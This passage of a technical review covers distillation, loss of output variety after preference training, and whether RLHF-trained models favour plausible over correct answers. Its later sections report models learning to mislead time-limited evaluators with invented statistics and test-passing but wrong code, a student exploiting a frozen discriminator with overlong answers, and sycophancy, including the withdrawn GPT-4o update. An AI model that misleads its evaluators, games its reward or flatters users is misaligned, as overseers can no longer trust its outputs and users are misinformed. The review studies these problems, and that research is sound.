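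Giving the 3B student a stronger 7B discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. Skipping the discriminator's warmup lowered the 7B student's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below its score with finetuning alone. Chi and colleagues conclude that the two networks need to be balanced. If one is much stronger than the other, the discriminator's scores give the student little useful information about which of its own answers are better.

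### Modes within the student's reach

Chi and colleagues also ran a toy experiment in which the teacher produced the numbers 0 to 9 from a distribution with several peaks. The student, a single Gaussian, learned only from samples. Supervised finetuning spread the student over all the numbers, whereas GAD concentrated it on the modes it could reach.

The formula for the ideal discriminator explains this result. If the discriminator is close to ideal, raising the average score lowers the reverse KL between student and teacher, as with Nowozin and colleagues' generator update. Finetuning lowers the forward KL instead.

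Chi and colleagues suggest that mode-seeking also makes distillation more effective in language models, but their evidence is indirect. The toy student, unlike a flexible language model, could not have come close to matching its teacher. They also don't measure how varied the language models' answers were, so the higher scores could have another cause, such as training on the student's own text.

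### A frozen discriminator and an updated one

In another experiment, Chi and colleagues finetuned the student, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes, and then froze the discriminator. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. In GAD, which keeps updating the discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

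A frozen discriminator has learned only from the finetuned student's answers, so its scores for very long answers are extrapolations. If those scores are too high, nothing corrects them. An updated discriminator soon trains on the long answers as examples of the student's work and scores them lower. The experiment is consistent with this explanation, but it is a single comparison, and the two discriminators also had different training schedules.

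GAD didn't remove the drift entirely. All five students wrote longer answers than the teacher on the LMSYS-Chat prompts, by up to a third. If a student matched the teacher's distribution, its answers would have the same average length as the teacher's.

In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether the judge needs updating as the student trains. They replaced the discriminator with DPO, using the teacher's answers as the preferred ones and the student's answers from before training as the rejected ones. Across four students and four sets of prompts, this matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 cases. For the 7B model, it took about 4 hours instead of 40. Collecting new rejected answers partway through training worsened the results. One student's score fell from 49.2 to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when the new answers were collected.

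These results don't contradict the frozen-discriminator experiment. DPO made one pass over fixed pairs and never scored new answers, so training could not find weaknesses in a judge. DPO's theoretical target is still extreme. By the formula for the ideal score, a perfect fit would multiply the finetuned student's probabilities by (*p*/*q*₀)^(1/β), where *q*₀ is the original student. Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. A perfect fit would therefore exaggerate the teacher's habits, but a single pass probably stops well short of one.

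### Keeping the student's old mistakes

An updated discriminator has its own weakness. Ma and colleagues, at Meta AI, point out that GAD's discriminator learns only from the student's latest answers. If the student stops making a mistake for a while, the discriminator gets no more examples of it and may fail to penalise the mistake if the student makes it again. A similar weakness let the plate generator switch from 3s to 8s and back.

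The scores can also depend too heavily on the latest batch. In Ma and colleagues' example, a teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student currently does the reverse. The ideal score of A is then 2.77 above that of B. If half of the student answers used to train the discriminator come from an earlier period, when the student gave A and B equally often, the gap shrinks to 2.01. A still scores higher, but the gap depends less on the student's most recent answers.

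Persistent-negative distillation keeps a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and draws half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still learns only from scores on its new answers. The pool covers about 16 updates, so it protects against short-term forgetting but not against the return of a much older mistake.

Ma and colleagues tested this on a Qwen2.5 and a Llama 3.1 student, with three language models as judges and four sets of prompts. The new method beat GAD in all 24 combinations, by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points depending on the student and judge. The combinations share prompts and reference answers, so the 24 results are not independent. For the Qwen2.5 student, GAD's average advantage over finetuning also depended on the judge, at 1.9 points with one and 0.1 with another.

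They also measured how often the discriminator could pick out the teacher's answer from a pair before each of 748 updates. With the pool, its accuracy varied less and fell below chance once instead of six times. But average accuracy was about 90% with either method. At the theoretical equilibrium it would be 50%, so the students in this run were still easy to tell from the teacher. The data distribution is what an ideal discriminator would reward, and these models did not reach it.

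### Did the answers become more correct?

GPT-4o was instructed to rate accuracy along with helpfulness, relevance and level of detail, but it had no answer key. The appendix to the GAD paper reports more GPT-4o scores and answer lengths but no test of factual accuracy. The scores therefore show that GAD's answers became more plausible to GPT-4o and to people, and some of that gain may come from length. The 14B student scored slightly higher than its teacher, which closer imitation alone wouldn't explain. Chi and colleagues also chose which version of each student to report partly by its GPT-4o score. The evaluations of SODA and persistent negatives also rely on language models as judges.

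Later work did test GAD on questions with known answers. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter student with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. They compared GAD with two methods in which GPT-5.2 also judged the student's answers, either with one overall score or against a list of criteria written for each prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

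| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 35.7 |
| GAD | 27.5 | 36.0 |
| Overall score from GPT-5.2 | 62.5 | 36.3 |
| Criteria checked by GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 36.5 |

GAD made the answers slightly more accurate, but the other methods did far better in mathematics. When the student could reason at length before answering, GAD's gain on AIME shrank to 0.2 points. Hong and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could tell student from teacher so easily that it gave all student answers nearly the same score. The judges also differed in ability, since GPT-5.2 can solve many of these problems itself, while GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student. None of these tests covers the factual questions that people ask a chatbot, such as when a bridge opened.

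Output that resembles the teacher's is also not necessarily correct. Hong and colleagues checked whether a larger teacher model gave higher probability to correct solutions of AIME problems. A randomly chosen correct solution had a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one only 35% of the time. However, they pooled solutions from differently trained students, some of which had learned to match the teacher's probabilities and were less accurate than the others. This could account for part of the result.

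An experiment on repairing code separates style from correctness more cleanly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a discriminator to distinguish programmers' bug fixes from a model's. The discriminator received the problem, the faulty program and the proposed fix, so an ideal one could have recognised fixes that don't work. When its score was the only reward, the model learned to make small edits like a programmer's but did not fix more bugs. Damani and colleagues then gave a reward of zero to any fix that failed the tests and used the discriminator's score for the rest. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed small. Rewarding only the test results also improved accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite the whole program.

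## Loss of variety after preference training and attempts to prevent it

If preference training concentrates a model on whatever its judge scores highest, the model's answers should become more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test of this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They took a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had been trained to summarise Reddit posts by supervised finetuning, trained it further with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries per post from each version for 500 posts.

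They measured variety by counting distinct word sequences, by comparing the summaries' embeddings, and by looking for contradictions between summaries. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a separate network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On the first two measures, the RLHF model's summaries of a post were much more alike than the finetuned model's. Contradictions were about equally common for both models. RLHF also made summaries of *different* posts more alike, but to a lesser extent.

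The reward model alone doesn't explain the loss of variety across posts. When Kirk and colleagues used it only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the finetuned model, the chosen summaries varied from post to post at least as much as that model's ordinary summaries, in both word sequences and meaning. Strengthening the KL penalty by raising β moves the theoretical target towards the reference model, which was more varied than the trained model, yet the summaries became worse and less varied. Kirk and colleagues don't explain this, but training may have stopped far from its target.

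### Similar answers within and across models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 finished chatbots each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests came from real conversations, and one asked for a motto for a social media page. They measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated texts. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two of the Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto.

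These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to one request normally are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) estimated this using answers from 43 of the original models. It selected pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. This is a real excess, by a factor of two or three, but it looks far larger when the baseline is answers to unrelated requests, which have a median similarity of 0.11.

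The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. A two-dimensional plot of the answers' embeddings showed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each of 2,150 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%, so the answers were more concentrated than two groups would suggest, despite a long tail of rare ideas. But time was among the least varied of twelve topics they tested on newer models. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a usable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting one but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

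Random choice is a cleaner test because the correct distribution is known. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models should have picked evenly among several options, they gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the most likely option scored over 14 nats above another, making it about 1.2 million times as likely. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would halve that gap but still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1. The paper attributes the problem to training for instruction following.

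There is much less evidence on preference-tuned image models. *Generative AI mode collapse* gives the recognisable "Midjourney look" as an example of lost variety, but this is an impression, not a measurement. Wang and colleagues also found a loss in controlled image experiments, but they tested distillation rather than preference training.

### Success in one attempt and in many

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make a model more accurate on a single attempt but reduce the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original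 models overtook them on every benchmark as *k* grew to tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Suppose, for example, that the base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and that after training it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

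| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

With so many attempts, a model could reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was valid. The pattern also held for programs, which are very unlikely to pass all their tests by chance.

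Lower randomness explains only part of the loss. Raising the trained model's temperature until both models had the same entropy improved its pass@*k* slightly, but the base model still scored higher. The reward doesn't favour this loss either, since a model that solves only the first problem gets a lower average reward than one that solves both. A more likely explanation is that the model uses the same weights for all problems. Frequent rewards on the first problem change those weights, and the model solves the second problem too rarely for its rewards to counteract the change.

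Teaching can add solutions that the base model lacks. In the same study, a model distilled from a stronger one beat its base model at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings, because the teacher supplies information that rewards alone don't.

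### Supervised finetuning can narrow a model first

Models often lose some of their variety before any judge scores their answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The Think version learned to reason at length from the outputs of two teacher models. The Instruct version learned to answer directly, from a wider range of sources. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meaning among 16 answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

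| Version | Supervised finetuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

In the Think version, supervised finetuning caused nearly all the loss of variety, leaving little for DPO to remove. The developers trained the Instruct version from the finetuned Think model, and this second round of supervised finetuning raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's. Supervised finetuning can thus raise or lower variety, probably depending on the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from its own experiments, and Zucchet and Linderman also attributed the lower entropy of the older OLMo 2 to its finetuning data. The Olmo 3 versions differ in format and starting point as well as in data, so comparing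 them can't isolate one cause.

RL-Zero's 93% is compatible with Yue and colleagues' results, despite the apparent conflict, because the two studies measure different things. A model's answers can still vary widely in meaning after it has lost the rare line of reasoning that solves a hard problem.

Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, which are not worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so the correct answers had also become more alike. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the drop came from removing mistakes.

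Varied wording can hide a loss of variety in meaning. On story prompts, the Think model's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Annotators who prefer familiar text

Preference data may favour common answers even if it accurately records what people like. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that annotators tend to choose the answer that a base model gives a higher probability, even when the answers are matched for correctness. This is called typicality bias. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove it, because a perfect reward model would reproduce it.

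The formula for the optimum shows how a small bias can become a large one. Suppose the reward is an answer's true quality *T*(*y*) plus a bonus for familiarity:

*R*(*y*) = *T*(*y*) + α log *p*_ref(*y*)

Substituting this into the formula gives

*G*(*y*) = *p*_ref(*y*)^(1 + α/β) exp(*T*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Without the bonus, the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good answers stays the same as under the reference model. The bonus raises that ratio to the power 1 + α/β. If one answer starts out 15 times as likely as the other and α equals β, it ends up 225 times as likely. If α is 0.01 and β is 0.001, the power is 11 and it ends up about 9 trillion times as likely.

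Even when answers are matched for correctness, annotators may prefer the likelier one because it is clearer or better organised, which would be good judgement rather than bias. Typicality bias also can't explain the loss of variety under verifiable rewards, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' task of picking 1 or 2, because no annotator is involved.

A reward model can give equally good answers different scores even when the annotators are unbiased. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from reward models and other automatic judges. Agreement with the human averages was clearly weaker among answers that people rated about equally. This is partly a statistical effect, because any noisy score correlates less with quality when quality hardly varies. It still affects training, because the differences between the scores of equally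 good answers are mostly error, which a small β magnifies.

### Rewarding rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the target itself, so that every good answer is equally likely. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds a few steps to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes a batch of answers, and the judge scores them.
2. A threshold τ separates the good answers from the rest. With verifiable rewards it can be a constant. With a reward model, it can be a high percentile of the batch's scores.
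3. The good answer with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor, *z*.
4. Each good answer *y* gets a new reward, *R*(*z*) + β (log *p*_ref(*z*) − log *p*_ref(*y*)). The other answers keep their old rewards.
5. The usual update follows, with the new rewards and the usual KL penalty.

The new reward is larger for answers that the reference model rarely gives, by exactly the amount needed to cancel that model's preference. Substituting this reward into the formula for *G*(*y*) turns the product of *p*_ref(*y*) and the exponential into *p*_ref(*z*) exp(*R*(*z*)/β), which is the same for every good answer.

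In the task of picking 1 or 2, suppose the reference model gives 1 three times as often as 2. The anchor is then 1, and an answer of 2 earns an extra β log 3 on top of a reward of 1. This bonus is 0.033 at β = 0.03 and only 0.0011 at β = 0.001. Many of the MARA runs learned to give both numbers almost equally often. They were as accurate as the ordinary runs, and the method worked with either a forward-KL or a reverse-KL penalty.

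MARA depends heavily on its threshold τ. Differences in quality above τ no longer count, so a wrong answer that the judge scores above τ becomes as likely a target as a right one. It gets a larger bonus if it is rare under the reference model. Because the new rewards apply only to answers in the batch, MARA can't bring back an answer that the model no longer produces.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 chatbot with a reward model and tested it on creative questions. They added MARA to the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO, and measured quality with a second reward model that was not used in training.

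| Training | Quality | Distinct word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The forward-KL version had the best quality and the most kinds of answer, beating RLOO by about two standard errors on both. The reverse-KL version's gain in kinds of answer was within the margin of error. Neither version recovered the base model's variety of meaning. One reason may be that MARA evens out the probabilities of individual texts, so an idea that the model can word in a thousand ways gets far more probability than one it can word in only a few.

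The last test was in drug discovery, where chemical language models propose molecules and simulations score them for binding strength and ease of synthesis. Variety has a direct value here, because researchers count how many *different* high-scoring molecules a model finds within a fixed number of simulations. The table compares REINVENT, an established method, with and without MARA, over five runs each:

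| Task | Minimum score | REINVENT | REINVENT with MARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 0.80 | 6,569 ± 186 | 6,834 ± 78 |
| SYNTH | 0.85 | 1,614 ± 407 | 1,796 ± 210 |
| ALL-AMIDE | 0.80 | 5,433 ± 184 | 5,635 ± 249 |
| ALL-AMIDE | 0.85 | 1,098 ± 88 | 1,235 ± 130 |

MARA found between 4% and 12% more molecules, but most of these gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The molecules didn't cover a wider range of structures. On the easier SYNTH setting, the number of clearly different structural groups was 59 with MARA and 67 without it, and in the other three settings the number hardly changed.

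### Changing the divergence in the penalty

Replacing the reverse-KL penalty with another divergence is an older idea, and the formulas show its limits. Write *t* = *q*(*y*)/*p*_ref(*y*) for the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. An f-divergence penalty is then β Σ *p*_ref(*y*) *f*(*t*). At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the objective, so the quantity

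*R*(*y*) − β *f*′(*t*)

must be equal for all the answers that the model still gives, where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. If *f* is smooth and strictly convex, its slope rises steadily with *t*, so answers with equal rewards must also have equal *t*. They keep the reference model's ratio under every such penalty, including both directions of KL. A different divergence can soften the effect of unequal rewards, as forward KL does. It can't make a rare correct proof more common relative to an equally rewarded common one. MARA can, because it changes the rewards.

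When the rewards are accurate, softening the effect of unequal rewards lets worse answers keep more of their probability. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work that used other f-divergences in RLHF and DPO. Variety improved but alignment with human preferences declined, and the amount of alignment lost for a given gain in variety depended on the divergence.

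Researchers disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile. *TMPO* argues for coverage in image models, while Dymetman's toy model was far more accurate with reverse KL. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, reverse KL gave better results at first, but forward KL gave better results after reinforcement learning.

Adding a penalty does not reliably protect variety in practice either. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with β = 0.001 to GRPO, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. If they applied the penalty in GRPO's usual way, with a roughly forward-KL gradient, then even the supposedly mode-covering direction did not preserve coverage.

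### Prompts that draw out other answers

A model that nearly always gives one answer may still be able to produce others. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor on 15 models and 12 topics. In one, they asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the share of answers that couldn't be classified roughly doubled, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the metaphors.

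Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method meant to counter typicality bias, has the model write out a distribution over responses. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model is prompted for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The method makes use of the fact that models can describe distributions they cannot sample from, as *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found. The quality of the model's stated probabilities limits how well the method works.

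Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't restore variety on their own, because the Think models' answers stayed just as similar when the researchers suppressed the written reasoning. This result rules out the reasoning format as the cause, but it is little evidence about whether rewording the request would help. Jiang and colleagues give a more practical reason to change the training, which is that users shouldn't have to configure anything to get varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a chatbot's provider could also do that work for users by rewriting prompts behind the scenes.

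### Tasks that reward coverage

Greater variety brings little benefit on school-level mathematics. Every Olmo 3 model that Karouzos and colleagues tested, including the base model, solved between 94% and 97% of the problems within 16 attempts. In a single attempt, the Think model solved 93% and the base model 56%, so the Think model, which is the less varied of the two, is the better choice for someone who wants one answer to such a problem.

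Coverage is useful when a fast, reliable check can pick the best of many attempts. Unit tests do this for programs, and simulations do it less reliably for molecules. Without such a check, 256 answers are of little use if only one is right, even though pass@256 counts the problem as solved. Variety among attempts also matters during reinforcement learning, because a model can't learn from a correct solution it never generates.

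The loss of variety is harder to judge for stories. An automatic judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though their variety of meaning had fallen by 63%. Each reader gets a better story, but the stories are more similar across readers. For questions about contested values, a good set of answers should include a range of views. On a collection of such questions, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety, more than its average loss over all tasks.

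## Whether preference-trained language models favour plausible answers over correct ones

A model that has lost variety may be right more often or less often than before, depending on which answers it kept. Take an invented example. Someone asks a factual question, and the reference model gives the correct answer 50% of the time, a persuasive wrong answer 30% of the time and "I don't know" the other 20%. One judge slightly prefers the persuasive answer, and another slightly prefers the correct one. At β = 0.1, the formula for the optimum gives these targets:

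| Answer | Reference | Reward, first judge | Target, first judge | Reward, second judge | Target, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 1.0 | 18% | 1.2 | 92% |
| Persuasive but wrong | 30% | 1.2 | 82% | 1.0 | 8% |
| "I don't know" | 20% | 0 | 0.0003% | 0 | 0.0002% |

Both targets are narrow, but a model that reached the first would be wrong 82% of the time, while one that reached the second would be right 92% of the time. The reference model's preference for the correct answer can offset a reward gap of only 0.1 × log(0.5/0.3), or about 0.05, so it gives little protection against a judge that favours the wrong answer. Both targets also give almost no probability to "I don't know", because neither judge rewards it.

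The effect of preference training on accuracy depends on how often real judges prefer wrong answers to right ones and on how they rate answers that admit doubt.

### Evaluators with three to ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran an early test on models with 7 billion parameters. They distinguished three rewards. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that verdict, because asking people to judge every answer during training would cost too much.

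The first task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it in separate runs with a task-specific reward model and a general one. The first learned from people's verdicts on such arguments, and the second from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

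The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all of them. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model for programs, so in training they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63).

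Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the answers to questions about a passage, with three minutes for each question and the passage available. Ten students with programming experience evaluated the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

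| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positives, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were less accurate than a coin toss. If about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, the changes in approval and in wrong verdicts also imply that the share of correct answers that evaluators approved fell by roughly ten percentage points.

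Careless evaluators don't explain these results. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes when judging the model's outputs after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after RLHF, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF.

RLHF changed how the models were wrong. Before RLHF, the argument for a wrong answer sometimes supported one option at the start and the other by the end. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One included made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%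 of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

A model can become more accurate without becoming more plausible. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward as a control, correctness rose and false positives increased much less than with the training reward. On QuALITY, however, the answers came with weak explanations, because the reward did nothing to improve them, and many evaluators marked themselves as unsure.

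### A judge without the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reran the QuALITY experiment with the original code and found that both networks lacked essential information. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, which is also missing from Wen and colleagues' list of the training inputs. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as insufficient to settle the question.

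Under these conditions a model has little chance to learn which answer is right, but it can learn to argue well for either. In the rerun, each trained model favoured one option, A or B, and chose it in about 98% of its answers. The supervised model supplied with the code already chose B in 88.5% of cases, so part of this bias existed before reinforcement learning.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both networks the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy after training was about 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment. They report the starting accuracy as 49% in the main text and 36% in the appendix, so accuracy clearly rose during training, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

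In another run, they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage matters a great deal. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the newer model or the new instructions had already removed the decline seen in the original result.

The critique by Chandna and colleagues is also limited, because they tested only the general reward and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The control with the true reward also counts in favour of the original experiment. If that control used the same shortened passages, the model could still learn something about which answers were right when the reward depended on correctness.

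For programming, they found that the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit might have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they didn't retrain the model without it, so their criticism weakens the programming result less than the QuALITY one. However, the programming model's training reward was a simple rule rather than a model of human preferences.

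Wen and colleagues' measurements still stand, but they apply more narrowly, to cases where the judge can't check the answer. Such cases are common enough, since much feedback on chatbots comes, as Wen and colleagues point out, from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on a comparison. When both the judge and the model can read the source text, the rerun suggests that ordinary RLHF can make answers more accurate.

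### TruthfulQA before and after RLHF

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured truthfulness after each stage of training. They used three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They first used supervised finetuning to train each model on the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then trained one copy of the finetuned model with reinforcement learning and another with DPO.

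The test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of them about popular misconceptions. The models had to pick the correct answer from four or five options. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across all models and both methods. This is probably a relative fall, not 25 percentage points, because the paper's 31% improvement on an ethics test is relative (the error rate fell from 56.8% to an average of 39.3%).

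Supervised finetuning caused most of the fall, so a reward model can't be the main cause. Human judgement still played a part, since people had chosen the answers that the models learned to imitate. Finetuning can also do harm when it uses unfamiliar facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) that such finetuning may at first reduce false statements and later increase them.

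Two of Li and colleagues' other tests suggest that the models had simply become more likely to say yes. In one, the models had to say whether they agreed with stereotypes about groups of people, and their rate of agreement rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8. In the other, they had to say whether an action was wrong, and the correct answer was always yes. The models did worse on the first test and better on the second, as they would if they said yes more often, and these changes happened mostly or partly during supervised finetuning. Li and colleagues suggest that the preference data made the models more inclined to agree with users.

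The models also became more predictable at every stage. For Llama, the perplexity of its own outputs, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, fell from 6.38 to 6.10 after supervised finetuning and to 5.72 after reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues argue that this narrowing worsens the damage when the data favour the wrong answers, as in the first column of targets in the three-answer example.

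These models were small and learned from one general-purpose collection, and their reward model ranked only 69% of unseen comparisons correctly. Larger models with better data may behave differently.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's claims or preferences despite evidence against them. Sycophantic answers closely fit the definition of plausible, because the user is often the judge and already believes the wrong answer.

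*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues (2024) of the same Anthropic comparisons that Li and colleagues used. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training against a reward model sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. The 2026 paper also cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. That figure is for finished models, so it can't show which stage of training was responsible.

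A taste for agreement doesn't always win, because judges also value correctness. Suppose a reference model corrects a user's false belief 75% of the time and endorses it 25% of the time. A correction earns 0.1 for being right, an endorsement earns a bonus for agreeing, and β is 0.1. The target then depends on the bonus:

| Bonus for agreement | Share of corrections in the target |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 96% |
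| 0 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 52% |
| 0.4 | 13% |

With these invented numbers, preference training reduces sycophancy unless the bonus is above 0.1. More generally, RLHF can increase or reduce sycophancy depending on the bias in the comparison data, according to a result by Shapira and Benade reported in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the number of papers might suggest. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), earlier evidence that RLHF strengthens sycophancy is mostly observational and cannot separate the possible causes. The paper proposes changing training to block any increase in agreement while keeping the model as close as possible, by KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would produce.

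Tests can also misclassify a response as sycophantic when the model is only being polite or admitting uncertainty, without endorsing a false claim. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends asking a model the same factual question while varying the user's position, and measuring agreement, correctness and calibration separately.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to roll it back on 28 April because the updated model was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

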